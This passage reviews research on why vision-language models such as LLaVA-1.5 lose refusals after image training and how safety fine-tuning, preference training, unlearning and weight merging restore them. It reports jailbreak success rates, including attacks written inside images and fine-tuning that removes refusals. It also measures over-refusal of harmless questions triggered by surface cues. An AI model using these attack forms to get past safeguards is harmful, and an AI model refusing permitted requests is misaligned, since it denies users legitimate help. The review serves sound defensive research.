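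Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared LLaVA-1.5 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with the language models they were built on. They asked each model 40 questions about prohibited topics, both directly and with jailbreak prompts, and labelled the 1,800 answers by hand. Every vision-language model gave harmful answers more often than its base language model. LLaVA gave 27.5% more harmful answers than Vicuna with jailbreak prompts and 6% more without them. The labellers agreed moderately on a sample of 100 answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement.

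The vision-language models in this comparison always received an image, either a relevant photograph or a blank image, so the result combines the effect of the new weights with the effect of including an image in the prompt. Some of the models may also have been trained on the jailbreak prompts, since their developers had not disclosed all the training data.

### Harmful training data explains part of the loss

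Zong and colleagues used LLaMA-Guard to screen LLaVA-1.5's training data and found 247 unsafe examples among roughly 665,000, or about 0.04%. These included sexual material, insults to religious groups and jailbreak prompts. Zong and colleagues then retrained the models without these examples.

At 7B, the retraining closed about a quarter of the gap between LLaVA and Vicuna on harmful XSTest questions and a little over half of it on jailbreaks. At 13B, it closed about 44% of the gap on jailbreaks and more than three quarters of the gap on XSTest, though the XSTest improvement was only seven of 200 questions. A few hundred bad examples can therefore noticeably weaken refusals, but much of the loss remains without them. Lee and colleagues' filtered training run supports the same conclusion.

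The harmful examples also affected LoRA more than full fine-tuning. The 7B model trained with LoRA answered 31.0% of the harmful XSTest questions, compared with 26.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. With cleaned data, the figures were 21.5% for LoRA and 22.5% for full fine-tuning. Zong and colleagues infer that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples. So although LoRA tends to preserve a backbone's other abilities, it does not necessarily preserve refusals.

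Training on harmless data can weaken refusals even without images. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3 on harmless medical questions and answers. Its attack success rate rose from 4.4% to 15.3% on plain requests and from 36.7% to 95.8% on jailbreaks. They had another model rewrite the same answers as itemized lists without changing their meaning. When Llama-3 was trained on the rewritten answers instead, the rates were 4.5% and 70.3%. The benefit of rewriting varied among models and datasets, but the result shows that the form of the answers matters as well as their content. This could be relevant to LLaVA-1.5, which was trained on many answers of a single word or phrase, unlike a typical chat model's replies.

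### Lost refusals or a habit of complying

Pantazopoulos and colleagues think forgetting is the most plausible explanation for the weaker refusals. A model can lose the ability to refuse harmful requests, as it can with any other task, if later training doesn't include examples of it. They note that nobody collected refusals of malicious prompts for LLaVA's training data.

Wang and colleagues also blame the lack of refusals in the training data, but argue that the model keeps its ability to refuse and merely learns to comply with whatever it receives. To test this, they took 2,000 harmless conversations about medical images, replaced one answer in each with a plain refusal, and mixed in 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. Training on this mixture made LLaVA-1.5 significantly safer, even though the added data contained no harmful requests to teach it what to refuse. They conclude that the model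 still knew what to refuse. However, a model that had become more reluctant to answer anything would also score as safer, so the result supports their conclusion only to the extent that the model kept answering harmless requests.

Lee and colleagues looked for the change inside the network. They gave harmful questions to LLaMA-2-Chat and to versions of it from early, middle and late in image training, and compared the vectors at the last token of each layer. Their measure was cosine similarity:

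$$\text{sim}_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot h'_\ell}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h'_\ell\|}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the original model's vector at layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the image-trained model's. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Earlier research on text models had identified layers 6 to 14 as most involved in recognizing malicious requests.

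Lee and colleagues tested whether the middle layers were responsible by repeating the image training with different groups of layers frozen. The similarities alone could not show this, because the deepest layers diverged even more and any early change carries through to later layers. The fully trained model in this test had an attack success rate of 58.6% on text, compared with 54.4% in their main results. Freezing layers 6 to 14 reduced it to 41.3%. Freezing the first six layers gave 65.3%, and freezing layers 15 to 31 gave 61.6%, so the benefit depended on which layers were frozen, not how many. Changes in the middle layers appear to account for about a third of the loss on text. They account for little of the failure on images, where the attack success rate stayed at 91.5%.

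### How an image shifts the model's internal state

Attaching an image can weaken refusals without any further change to the weights. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave the same LLaVA-1.5-7B model harmful questions with and without images. The images were harmless, and the questions made sense without them. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the questions as text alone and to 61.5% with the images attached. With a blank image the rate was 56.9%, so the content of the image hardly mattered. With a written caption in place of the image, the rate was 5.5%.

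Forgetting cannot explain this difference, because the model's weights were the same in every case. Liu, Shang and colleagues found that the model's internal vectors for prompts with images form a separate cluster from those for text prompts. The backbone learned to refuse while processing text, and they propose that its refusals do not carry over to the region where image prompts fall. They tested this by estimating the shift with a meaningless image and reversing it:

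$$h^* = h(q,v) + \alpha\,[h(q) - h(q,v_0)]$$

In this equation, $h(q,v)$ is the internal vector for question $q$ with image $v$, $h(q)$ is the vector for the question alone, $v_0$ is the meaningless image, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The bracketed term points from the image region back toward the text region. The correction requires no retraining. It reduced the unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2% and the model's score on ScienceQA, a test of school science, from 68.0% to 66.1%.

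Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, traced the gap between image and text vectors to the first training stage, when only the connector is trained. Models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71 after instruction tuning. That correlation covers only a handful of models, so their intervention is better evidence. They added a penalty to connector training for the distance between image and text vectors, which reduced unsafe answers by up to 16.3% without lowering general performance.

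The two explanations account for different parts of the loss of refusals. A shift caused by images cannot affect a prompt that has no image, so the rise in successful text attacks must come from the changed weights. Both problems can affect prompts with images, which would explain why freezing the middle layers helped against text attacks but did little against image attacks.

### Safety training with examples or preferences

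Lee and colleagues tried to restore the refusals with SFT and with DPO. For SFT they used VLGuard, a set of images with example refusals and harmless answers, which they either mixed into LLaVA's instruction data or trained on afterwards. For DPO they used text-only preference data from SafeRLHF or image preference data from SPA-VL. They ran DPO on Tulu-2 7B, which has the same architecture as LLaMA-2-Chat but had received only SFT, because LLaMA-2-Chat's earlier RLHF would have made the effect of more preference training hard to isolate.

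The table gives attack success rates, XSTest refusals and accuracy on three tests of image understanding, all in percent.

| Model | Text attacks | Image attacks | XSTest refusals | MMBench | MME | SEEDBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat with image training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 65.3 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| The same, safety SFT mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 66.1 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| The same, safety SFT afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 2.0 | 64.3 |
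| Tulu-2 with image training | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| The same, DPO on text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 65.3 |
| The same, DPO on image preferences | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 66.4 |

Mixing safety examples into the instruction data nearly eliminated successful image attacks, but most of the text attacks still worked. Although the average success rate for image attacks was low, the rate on SIUO was still 39.5%. Safety SFT after image training stopped almost all attacks of both kinds, but the model then refused 73.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, more than the original LLaMA-2-Chat did.

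Lee and colleagues also report a large fall in average helpfulness after this sequential training and suggest that the model may have lost what it had learned about images. The individual scores make that unlikely, because MMBench fell by only 5.2 points and SEEDBench by 2.8, while MME fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing would get about half of MME's yes/no questions right, so a score of 2.0% suggests the model refused or replied in a form the scoring program could not match, even if it could still recognize what was in the pictures.

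Preference data with images reduced attacks much more than text-only data. Text-only preferences lowered the image attack rate only from 95.4% to 90.8%, while preferences with images lowered it to 14.0%. Text-only preferences reduced text attacks by 24 points, and preferences with images reduced them more. But the data with images also tripled refusals on XSTest and lowered the MME score by 13 points. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of images.

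Other text-only training has transferred to images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) used unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing harmful answers. Unlearning on text alone reduced the success rates of both text and image attacks to below 8%, and adding images to the training data gave no further benefit. The weak transfer in Lee and colleagues' experiment may therefore be specific to DPO, their dataset or the strength of the training.

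The main results don't show whether SFT or DPO works better, because the two methods start from different backbones. To remove that confound, Lee and colleagues also ran both on a Vicuna-based model. After sequential SFT, about 1% of text and image attacks succeeded, but the refusal rate on XSTest was 92.8%. After DPO with image preferences, 33.9% of text attacks and 21.3% of image attacks succeeded, and the refusal rate was 57.0%. As in the main results, SFT prevented more attacks but caused more over-refusal. The two methods still used different data, so the difference may come from the examples rather than the training objective.

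### Merging a safe model with a capable one

Lee and colleagues propose weight merging as a way to keep refusals without the over-refusal. They took the model with sequential safety SFT, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$, and a second copy of the image-trained model with extra training on conversations about images, $\theta_{\text{chat}}$. They then averaged every weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

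With the preferred $\alpha$ of 0.4, a weight of 0.20 in the safe model and 0.30 in the chat model becomes 0.26 in the merged model. Averaging the weights one by one is meaningful because both models have the same structure and come from the same image-trained model. Merging needs no further training once the two models exist.

The merged model had an attack success rate of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, as low as the safe model's. It averaged 61.6% on the three image-understanding tests, close to the 64.3% that Lee and colleagues report for the model without safety training. Almost all of the recovery must have come from MME, because the other two scores had fallen by only eight points combined. Two more elaborate merging methods, TIES and DARE, did slightly worse than plain averaging.

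With Vicuna, merging lowered the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model refused from 92.8% to 31.1%, while attack success rates stayed at about 1%. However, the merged model's average image-understanding score was 49.4%, nearly 12 points below that of the model without safety training. Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for the LLaMA-2 model using the same tests they report, so that model's results are probably somewhat optimistic.

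A fine-tuned model can also be merged with the original chat model, which removes the need for safety examples. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, a 2024 paper on text models, found that averaging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from reduced the loss of safety and preserved performance on the new task. Merging may hurt performance on the new task more in vision-language models. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) found that merges that gave the original backbone 75% of the weight answered in the right language almost every time but did worse on image tests.

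### Results from 2025 and 2026

LLaVA's developers relied on the backbone's refusals. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) notes that newer model families, including Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, have begun to include safety training after the model learns to use images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in ten recent models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows seven of them. The first two columns of figures use openly harmful questions, and the last uses a neutral question about a harmful image.

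| Model | Harmful question, no image: refused (%) | Harmful question, harmful image: refused (%) | Neutral question, harmful image: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 |

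Attaching a picture to an openly harmful question no longer reduces refusals as drastically as it did in LLaVA-1.5. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V refused much less often with the picture. Models refuse less reliably when the harm is in the image and the question is neutral. All ten models refused more often when the image contained harmful writing than when it showed a harmful scene, which suggests that refusals still depend largely on text. The study did not test the models' text-only backbones, so it cannot show how much safety each model lost during image training or regained afterwards.

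In newer models, refusals learned from text can help separate unsafe images from safe ones. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a "refusal direction" for Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 by taking the average internal vector for text requests that a model refuses and subtracting the average for those it accepts. The vectors for safe and unsafe images both pointed strongly along this direction, so it barely distinguished them. Subtracting the average vector for randomly colored images moved the unsafe images toward refusal and the safe ones toward acceptance. This supports the idea that a component common to all images obscures the model's internal information about harm. In these models, though, the component points toward refusal, so it cannot simply be the same shift that made LLaVA-1.5 comply.

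Refusal rates still depend heavily on the form of the task. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one vision-language model refused 78.0% of harmful questions about images but only 9.7% when the same harm came as a request to locate something in the picture. Additional safety training raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%.

Later training can weaken a model's refusals again. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that general-purpose fine-tuning of Qwen2-VL-7B's language model raised the share of harmful requests it did not refuse from 0.38% to 45.38%.

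## Restoring refusals in LLaVA-1.5: safety examples and preference data

Training on a few thousand examples is enough to make LLaVA-1.5 decline almost every ordinary harmful request. But the model then also declines many harmless ones and may answer questions about images less accurately, as Lee and colleagues' attempts at safety training already suggested. Most of the evidence comes from VLGuard, a dataset of example answers for SFT, and SPA-VL, a dataset of preference pairs. In controlled experiments on the 7B model, the content of the examples mattered at least as much as the choice between SFT and DPO.

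### VLGuard: example refusals

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard from 2,000 images, 977 harmful (such as hateful memes) and 1,023 harmless. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the instructions and answers. Each harmful image has one instruction, and the answer explains what is wrong with the image. Each harmless image has two instructions, a harmless one with a normal answer and a harmful one with a refusal. This gives about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs, a third of them harmless.

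They used VLGuard in two ways. The first was to mix it into LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and repeat the instruction tuning. The second was to give the finished model an extra round of SFT on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, which took less than an hour on two GPUs. The table gives the results for the 7B model in percent. FigStep tests models with harmful instructions written inside an image.

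| Test | No safety training | VLGuard afterwards | VLGuard mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful requests with a simple jailbreak answered | 78.3 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| FigStep requests answered | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful requests about harmless images answered | 87.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Requests about harmful images answered | 72.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 91.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |

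Both versions resist the jailbreak far better than the backbone, Vicuna, and answer more of XSTest's harmless questions. VLGuard therefore does more than restore the refusals that image training removed.

The ordinary examples were essential to keep the model answering harmless questions. When Zong and colleagues left them out, it answered only 41.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, although its average on image-understanding tests hardly changed (61.6%, compared with 61.4% before safety training). The ordinary examples don't need to contain images, since 5,000 text-only instructions worked about as well as 5,000 LLaVA examples.

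The safety examples seem to need images. After SFT on a text-only safety dataset, the model refused plain harmful text but still answered 87.0% of the FigStep requests. Zong and colleagues also varied the number of VLGuard examples from 100 to 2,000. With a small number, the model already refused most plain harmful requests, and its resistance to the jailbreak kept improving as they added more.

### SPA-VL: preference pairs

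*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is about thirty times larger, with 93,258 pairs in its training set. To build it, the researchers took some 32,000 images from a public web collection and had Google's Gemini models write three prompts about each, designed to draw out harmful answers. Twelve vision-language models supplied the answers. GPT-4V then compared two answers to each prompt, judging harmlessness first and helpfulness only if the two were equally harmless. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and kept only consistent verdicts.

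The SPA-VL dataset is meant for RLHF, but GPT-4V chose the preferred answers instead of people. In samples that people also labelled, its choices matched theirs on 94% to 98% of pairs, so it is a reasonable substitute. Still, results with SPA-VL are evidence about preference training in general, and only indirect evidence about human feedback.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model to give responses that a separate reward model scores highly. On MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful questions with related images, the attack success rate fell from 20.5% to below 1% with either method. On their own set of 265 questions, it fell from 44.2% to zero. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the safest versions trained, DPO with 30,000 pairs and PPO with 90,000.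 With 90,000 pairs, DPO had an attack success rate of 1.5% on MM-SafetyBench.

Small amounts of this data had very little effect. DPO lowered the MM-SafetyBench rate only to 18.8% with 1,000 pairs, and to 4.5% with 5,000. PPO lowered it less, to 10.3% with 5,000 pairs. VLGuard worked with far fewer examples, but its usual recipe also uses a learning rate ten times higher and trains for three epochs instead of one.

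The variety of the answers also had a large effect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did three training runs with about 10,000 pairs each, using answers from only the three safest models, only the five least safe, or all twelve. Requests with a simple jailbreak then succeeded 65.4%, 60.8% and 6.5% of the time, respectively. This fits the DPO loss, which depends on the difference between the two answers in a pair. If both answers refuse, or both comply, the model learns little from the pair about when to refuse.

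The paper concludes that general ability did not decline significantly, and most of its image tests support that. On POPE, however, the F1 score fell from 85.9 to 80.3 after DPO on 90,000 pairs and to 82.1 after PPO. The drop could reflect worse perception or just a greater tendency to answer "no", which F1 penalizes.

The two datasets' papers also disagree about how often the untreated LLaVA-1.5-7B answers the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, a text-only test. Zong and colleagues report 6.5%, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues report 98.1%. A different system prompt or way of judging answers might explain the gap, but it is so wide that SPA-VL's improvement on AdvBench should not be compared with VLGuard's.

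SPA-VL compares 7B and 13B models, both trained on 30,000 pairs with LoRA. After DPO, the 13B model was safer on MM-SafetyBench (3.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.8% at 7B) but less safe on the 265-question set (18.2% compared with 14.0%). After PPO, the two sizes were within about two percentage points of each other on both tests. These results don't suggest that the larger model consistently gains more from safety training.

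### The cost in truthfulness, and a mismatched baseline

*Unveiling Trust*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, presents MultiTrust-X, a benchmark of 32 tasks covering truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Its ten scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. One truthfulness score, inherent truthfulness, covers perception, inference and factual questions, and a second measures how well the model handles misleading text or pictures. The table gives these scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with four safety treatments. ECSO and ETA try to detect and correct harm while the model is answering, without changing its weights.

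| Treatment | Inherent truthfulness | Truthfulness under misleading input | Jailbreak resistance | Average of all ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.06 | 48.41 | 37.37 | 48.45 |
| VLGuard, SFT | 47.95 | 38.75 | 97.63 | 67.40 |
| SPA-VL, DPO | 48.05 | 40.31 | 91.82 | 66.03 |
| ECSO | 51.89 | 38.37 | 59.20 | 50.92 |
| ETA | 51.10 | 39.02 | 74.14 | 55.49 |

In the reported scores, VLGuard makes the model much safer but lowers inherent truthfulness by six points and truthfulness under misleading input by almost ten. The second drop is suspicious because all eight treatments that Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested, including some aimed at hallucination and adversarial images, lowered this score by 8 to 13 points. It is hard to see why a filter against harmful answers would make a model so much easier to mislead. In their separate results for individual tasks, ECSO and ETA slightly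 raised the score for questions about misleading images, from 60.0 to 61.2 and 61.4 respectively.

The jailbreak scores suggest the cause. Each treated model's jailbreak score in the table is exactly the average of its scores on three tasks: attacks written inside an image, attacks combining text and image, and attacks in text. The untreated model's scores on these tasks are 56.92, 22.41 and 6.25, which average 28.53, but its listed jailbreak score is 37.37. Its row in the table is identical to its row in the benchmark's main leaderboard, while the study of treatments covered "a subset of tasks", according to the paper. The leaderboard row is therefore probably based on different tasks or weights.

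If so, the treated models can be compared with each other but not with the first row. The gain in jailbreak resistance is then larger than it appears, with VLGuard raising the score from about 28.5 to 97.6, and the loss of truthfulness is probably smaller. ECSO and ETA barely change how the model answers ordinary questions, so they can serve as a rough baseline. VLGuard scores three to four points lower than they do on inherent truthfulness, but no lower under misleading input. The same mismatch undermines the paper's finding that treatments for hallucination make the model easier to mislead.

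### Changing one feature of the safety data at a time

The controlled experiments in the same paper mostly avoid this problem because they compare one trained model with another. In the first experiment, on refusals, Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained one model on 2,000 safety examples from VLGuard, which are mainly refusals, and another on 2,000 preferred answers from SPA-VL, which include fewer refusals. They also trained both models on 5,000 ordinary examples, with the same settings.

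The VLGuard model scored 99.6 against attacks combining text and image, and the SPA-VL model scored 57.5. On a task where the model must identify objects and the risks of using them, the SPA-VL model did better, scoring 76.8 to the VLGuard model's 67.3. The VLGuard model often began its answers to these low-risk questions with "I'm sorry", which suggests that the share of refusals explains much of the difference. The two datasets also differ in their images and in who wrote the answers, which may explain some of it.

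Raising the number of SPA-VL examples from 200 to 5,000 improved jailbreak resistance and the overall score but lowered truthfulness. The next experiment kept VLGuard's safety examples fixed and varied the number of ordinary ones. With no ordinary examples, the score for advanced inference (commonsense, comparison and questions about time) was 50.8, down from 61.3 before safety training. Adding 2,000 ordinary examples raised it to 56.6, and 8,000 raised it to 59.1, recovering most of the loss, but 15,000 gave only 58.0. Resistance to attacks combining text and image stayed above 99 throughout.

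Another approach changes the form of the safety answers. Researchers had GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, write a chain of reasoning for each VLGuard answer, which they placed before the original answer. They trained only on this safety data.

| Task | No safety training | Direct answers | Reasoning, then the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic perception | 66.9 | 66.05 | 70.03 |
| Advanced inference | 61.27 | 50.79 | 54.97 |
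| Resisting attacks written in an image | 56.92 | 100.00 | 99.75 |
| Resisting attacks combining text and image | 22.41 | 99.90 | 98.91 |
| Resisting text attacks | 6.25 | 100.00 | 98.75 |

Direct answers had barely affected basic perception but had seriously weakened inference. Reasoning raised perception above its original level and recovered about 40% of the loss in inference. Jailbreak resistance fell by a point or less on average.

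It is less clear whether the reasoning about risk caused the improvement. In one published training example, the user asks for help sharing a picture of a political book. The reasoning describes the cover and gives its title, then lists possible harms and ends in the original refusal. Such text teaches the model to describe images as well as to weigh risks, and it provides many more tokens of GPT-4o's writing to learn from. A fairer control would put equally long image descriptions, with no discussion of risk, before the same answers.

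Zhang, Huang and colleagues built on this result with Reasoning-Enhanced Safety Alignment (RESA), which combines the 2,000 reasoned safety examples with 10,000 ordinary examples in the same format. RESA scored 54.5 for inherent truthfulness, compared with 48.0 for VLGuard, and 98.7 for jailbreak resistance. However, it used twice as many ordinary examples as the VLGuard model and took them from a newer LLaVA dataset, so its advantage does not come from reasoning alone. Its overall average was slightly lower than VLGuard's, at 66.3 compared with 67.4.

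The version with the highest average, 69.7, was trained without ordinary examples and used a vision encoder hardened against adversarial images. Its inherent truthfulness was only 41.7, so a developer who chose by the average alone would get a model that answers ordinary questions worse than any of the safety-trained models in the table above.

### SFT and DPO on the same preference data

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, SFT stopped more attacks than DPO, but SFT used VLGuard while DPO used SPA-VL. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used SPA-VL for both methods, with SFT using only the preferred answers.

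| MultiTrust-X task | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Basic perception | 71.10 | 73.03 |
| Advanced inference | 54.68 | 52.89 |
| Resisting attacks written in an image | 85.08 | 97.58 |
| Resisting attacks combining text and image | 51.06 | 77.87 |
| Resisting text attacks | 97.50 | 100.00 |
| Withholding personal details given earlier in a conversation | 10.33 | 100.00 |

With the same dataset, DPO made the model safer than SFT did. This supports the view that SFT did better in Lee and colleagues' experiment because VLGuard contains many refusals. The two methods were about equal on perception and inference. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to the rejected answers, which SFT does not use.

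The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because only the SFT model was trained for the study, while the DPO model came ready-made from the SPA-VL project. SFT used batches of 128 examples, whereas the SPA-VL project's settings for full DPO training specify batches of 8, with the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one pass through the data. These settings give DPO sixteen times as many updates for the same number of examples. The two runs may also have used different amounts of data, since the SPA-VL project trained DPO models on both 30,000 and 90,000 pairs.

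Some results suggest that the SFT model could have learned more. In the earlier experiment with refusal content, SFT on 2,000 of SPA-VL's preferred answers, at ten times the learning rate, scored 57.5 against attacks combining text and image, compared with 51.1 here. However, the stronger training did worse on text attacks (91.3), and only one of the two runs mixed in ordinary examples. SFT on VLGuard's refusals scored 99.6 on the combined attacks, well above DPO's 77.9. The evidence favors DPO on this dataset, but it doesn't show that SFT is a weak way to teach refusals.

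### Over-refusal and surface cues

XSTest contains only text, so it is limited evidence about harmless questions that come with a picture. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested such questions using the harmless parts of VLGuard and SPA-VL. They also tried two forms of unlearning, NPO and RMU, as alternatives to SFT. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent.

| Safety training | Harmful VLGuard requests answered | Harmful SPA-VL requests answered | Harmless VLGuard requests refused | Harmless SPA-VL requests refused |
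|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 46.4 | 0.4 | 14.7 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 0.2 | 14.3 | 4.5 | 68.7 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.2 | 13.6 | 2.7 | 60.4 |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5 | 18.5 | 2.5 | 16.6 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3 | 17.7 | 1.3 | 18.1 |

Safety training more than quadruples the refusal rate on SPA-VL's harmless questions, although it appears to have almost no side effects on VLGuard's own test set. Mixing in VLGuard also raised the 13B model's refusal rate, from 19.6% to 58.9%, so a larger backbone did not prevent the problem.

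Preference training can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In an example from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a picture shows a dog beside a sign saying that it ate someone's pretzels, and the user asks what should be done to the dog. Their DPO model trained on 30,000 preference pairs declined to give advice, while the version trained on 90,000 pairs suggested watching the dog for signs of illness.

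Chen and colleagues trace much of the over-refusal to the wording of VLGuard's training data, where the word "share" opens many harmful requests but no harmless ones. Rewording harmless VLGuard requests to begin with "Share" raised the refusal rate from 4.5% to 91.8% in the model trained with VLGuard mixed in, but left it at 0.4% in the untreated model. Masking the word reduced the probability of a refusal, which is direct evidence that the model was reacting to it. This reliance on wording can also let slightly reworded harmful requests get past the model's refusals.

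The model still seems to have learned something about harm. The VLGuard models answered over 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, despite their alarming words, and no more than 6% of the harmful ones. When Zong and colleagues removed all privacy examples from a sample of the training data, the model still refused every test request about images that exposed private information. This second result is weaker than it seems, because GPT-4V wrote the instructions for every category from one shared prompt, so privacy requests may resemble the other harmful requests in style. Most likely, the model learned something about both harm and phrasing, and relies more on phrasing when a question is unlike those it has seen.

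Unlearning avoids part of the problem because it does not pair harmful requests with refusals. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful examples toward a fixed random vector, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_u}\left[\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2\right]$$

where $D_u$ is the set of harmful examples, $M_\theta(x)$ is the vector at a chosen layer for example $x$, $u$ is the random vector and $c$ sets its length. NPO resembles DPO without the preferred answer:

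$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_u}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

This loss falls as the probability the model gives a harmful example drops relative to the probability the reference model gives it. Both methods also train the model on harmless examples to preserve its normal behavior.

After unlearning, the models refused harmless SPA-VL questions at a rate within four points of the untreated model's, and their accuracy on four standard question-answering tests fell by only about one or two points. But they often avoided harmful answers by giving irrelevant ones instead of refusing. After RMU, 94.0% of answers to harmful VLGuard requests were irrelevant and only 4.8% were refusals; after NPO, 46.4% were irrelevant. A user who gets an irrelevant answer doesn't learn that the model has declined.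 The measure of over-refusal counts only refusals, so it would miss irrelevant answers to harmless questions. The accuracy results make it unlikely that such answers are common for everyday questions, but the tests don't cover harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) still name spurious cues and over-refusal as common failings of safety SFT, and they use VLGuard as a baseline on models as recent as Qwen3-VL-8B. Their own method uses no refusals. They fine-tune models on neutral questions about 700 generated images with a threatening atmosphere, such as pictures of surveillance rooms and warning signs, and report fewer successful attacks and less over-refusal. They suggest that the images make the model more vigilant. However, they measure over-refusal by the refusal rate on MM-Vet, which is less demanding than XSTest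 because it tests general conversation.

### Separate preferences for helpfulness and safety

A single preference label has to combine helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. A blunt refusal, for example, may be the safest answer and also the least helpful. SPA-VL judges harmlessness first, so it settles every such conflict in favour of the safer answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead labels each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. Although its title refers to human feedback, at least some of the labels appear to come from GPT-4o, and the paper cites evidence that GPT-4o labels as accurately as people do.

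They also criticize SPA-VL because its images add little to the harm in its questions. When they removed the images, the attack success rate against Qwen2-VL-7B fell only from 10.8% to 4.0%, compared with a fall from 27.6% to 3.6% for their own dataset, BeaverTails-V. The two datasets differed little on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where removing the images lowered the rate by 19 points for SPA-VL and 22 for BeaverTails-V. This is unsurprising, since even a blank image can weaken LLaVA-1.5's refusals.

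Ji and colleagues train a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness labels and a cost model $C$ on the safety labels, where a positive cost means a harmful answer. The vision-language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping the cost at or below zero. In practice they solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\,J_C(\theta)\right]$$

Here $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost of the model's answers, and $\lambda$ is the weight on safety. The training procedure adjusts this weight as it goes:

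$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{proj}_{[0,\,\nu_{\max}]}\left[\lambda - \alpha\,(b - J_C(\theta))\right]$$

Here $b$ is the permitted cost, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a maximum $\nu_{\max}$. With $b = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, an average cost of 0.5 raises $\lambda$ by 0.05 per step, so harmful answers are penalized more heavily. An average cost of −0.2 lowers $\lambda$ by 0.02 per step, which gives helpfulness relatively more weight. Without the upper limit, training could collapse. With a fixed $\lambda$, the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish.

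GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 0.5 means no change. On five safety test sets, the method gave LLaVA-1.5-7B win rates of 0.58 to 0.85 for safety and 0.61 to 0.81 for helpfulness. Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model from 2024, also improved on both measures on all five sets. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on only one kind of label changed its safety much more. On BeaverTails-V, its safety win rate was 0.96 after PPO on the safety labels alone and 0.24 after DPO on the helpfulness labels alone, compared with 0.58 for the combined method.

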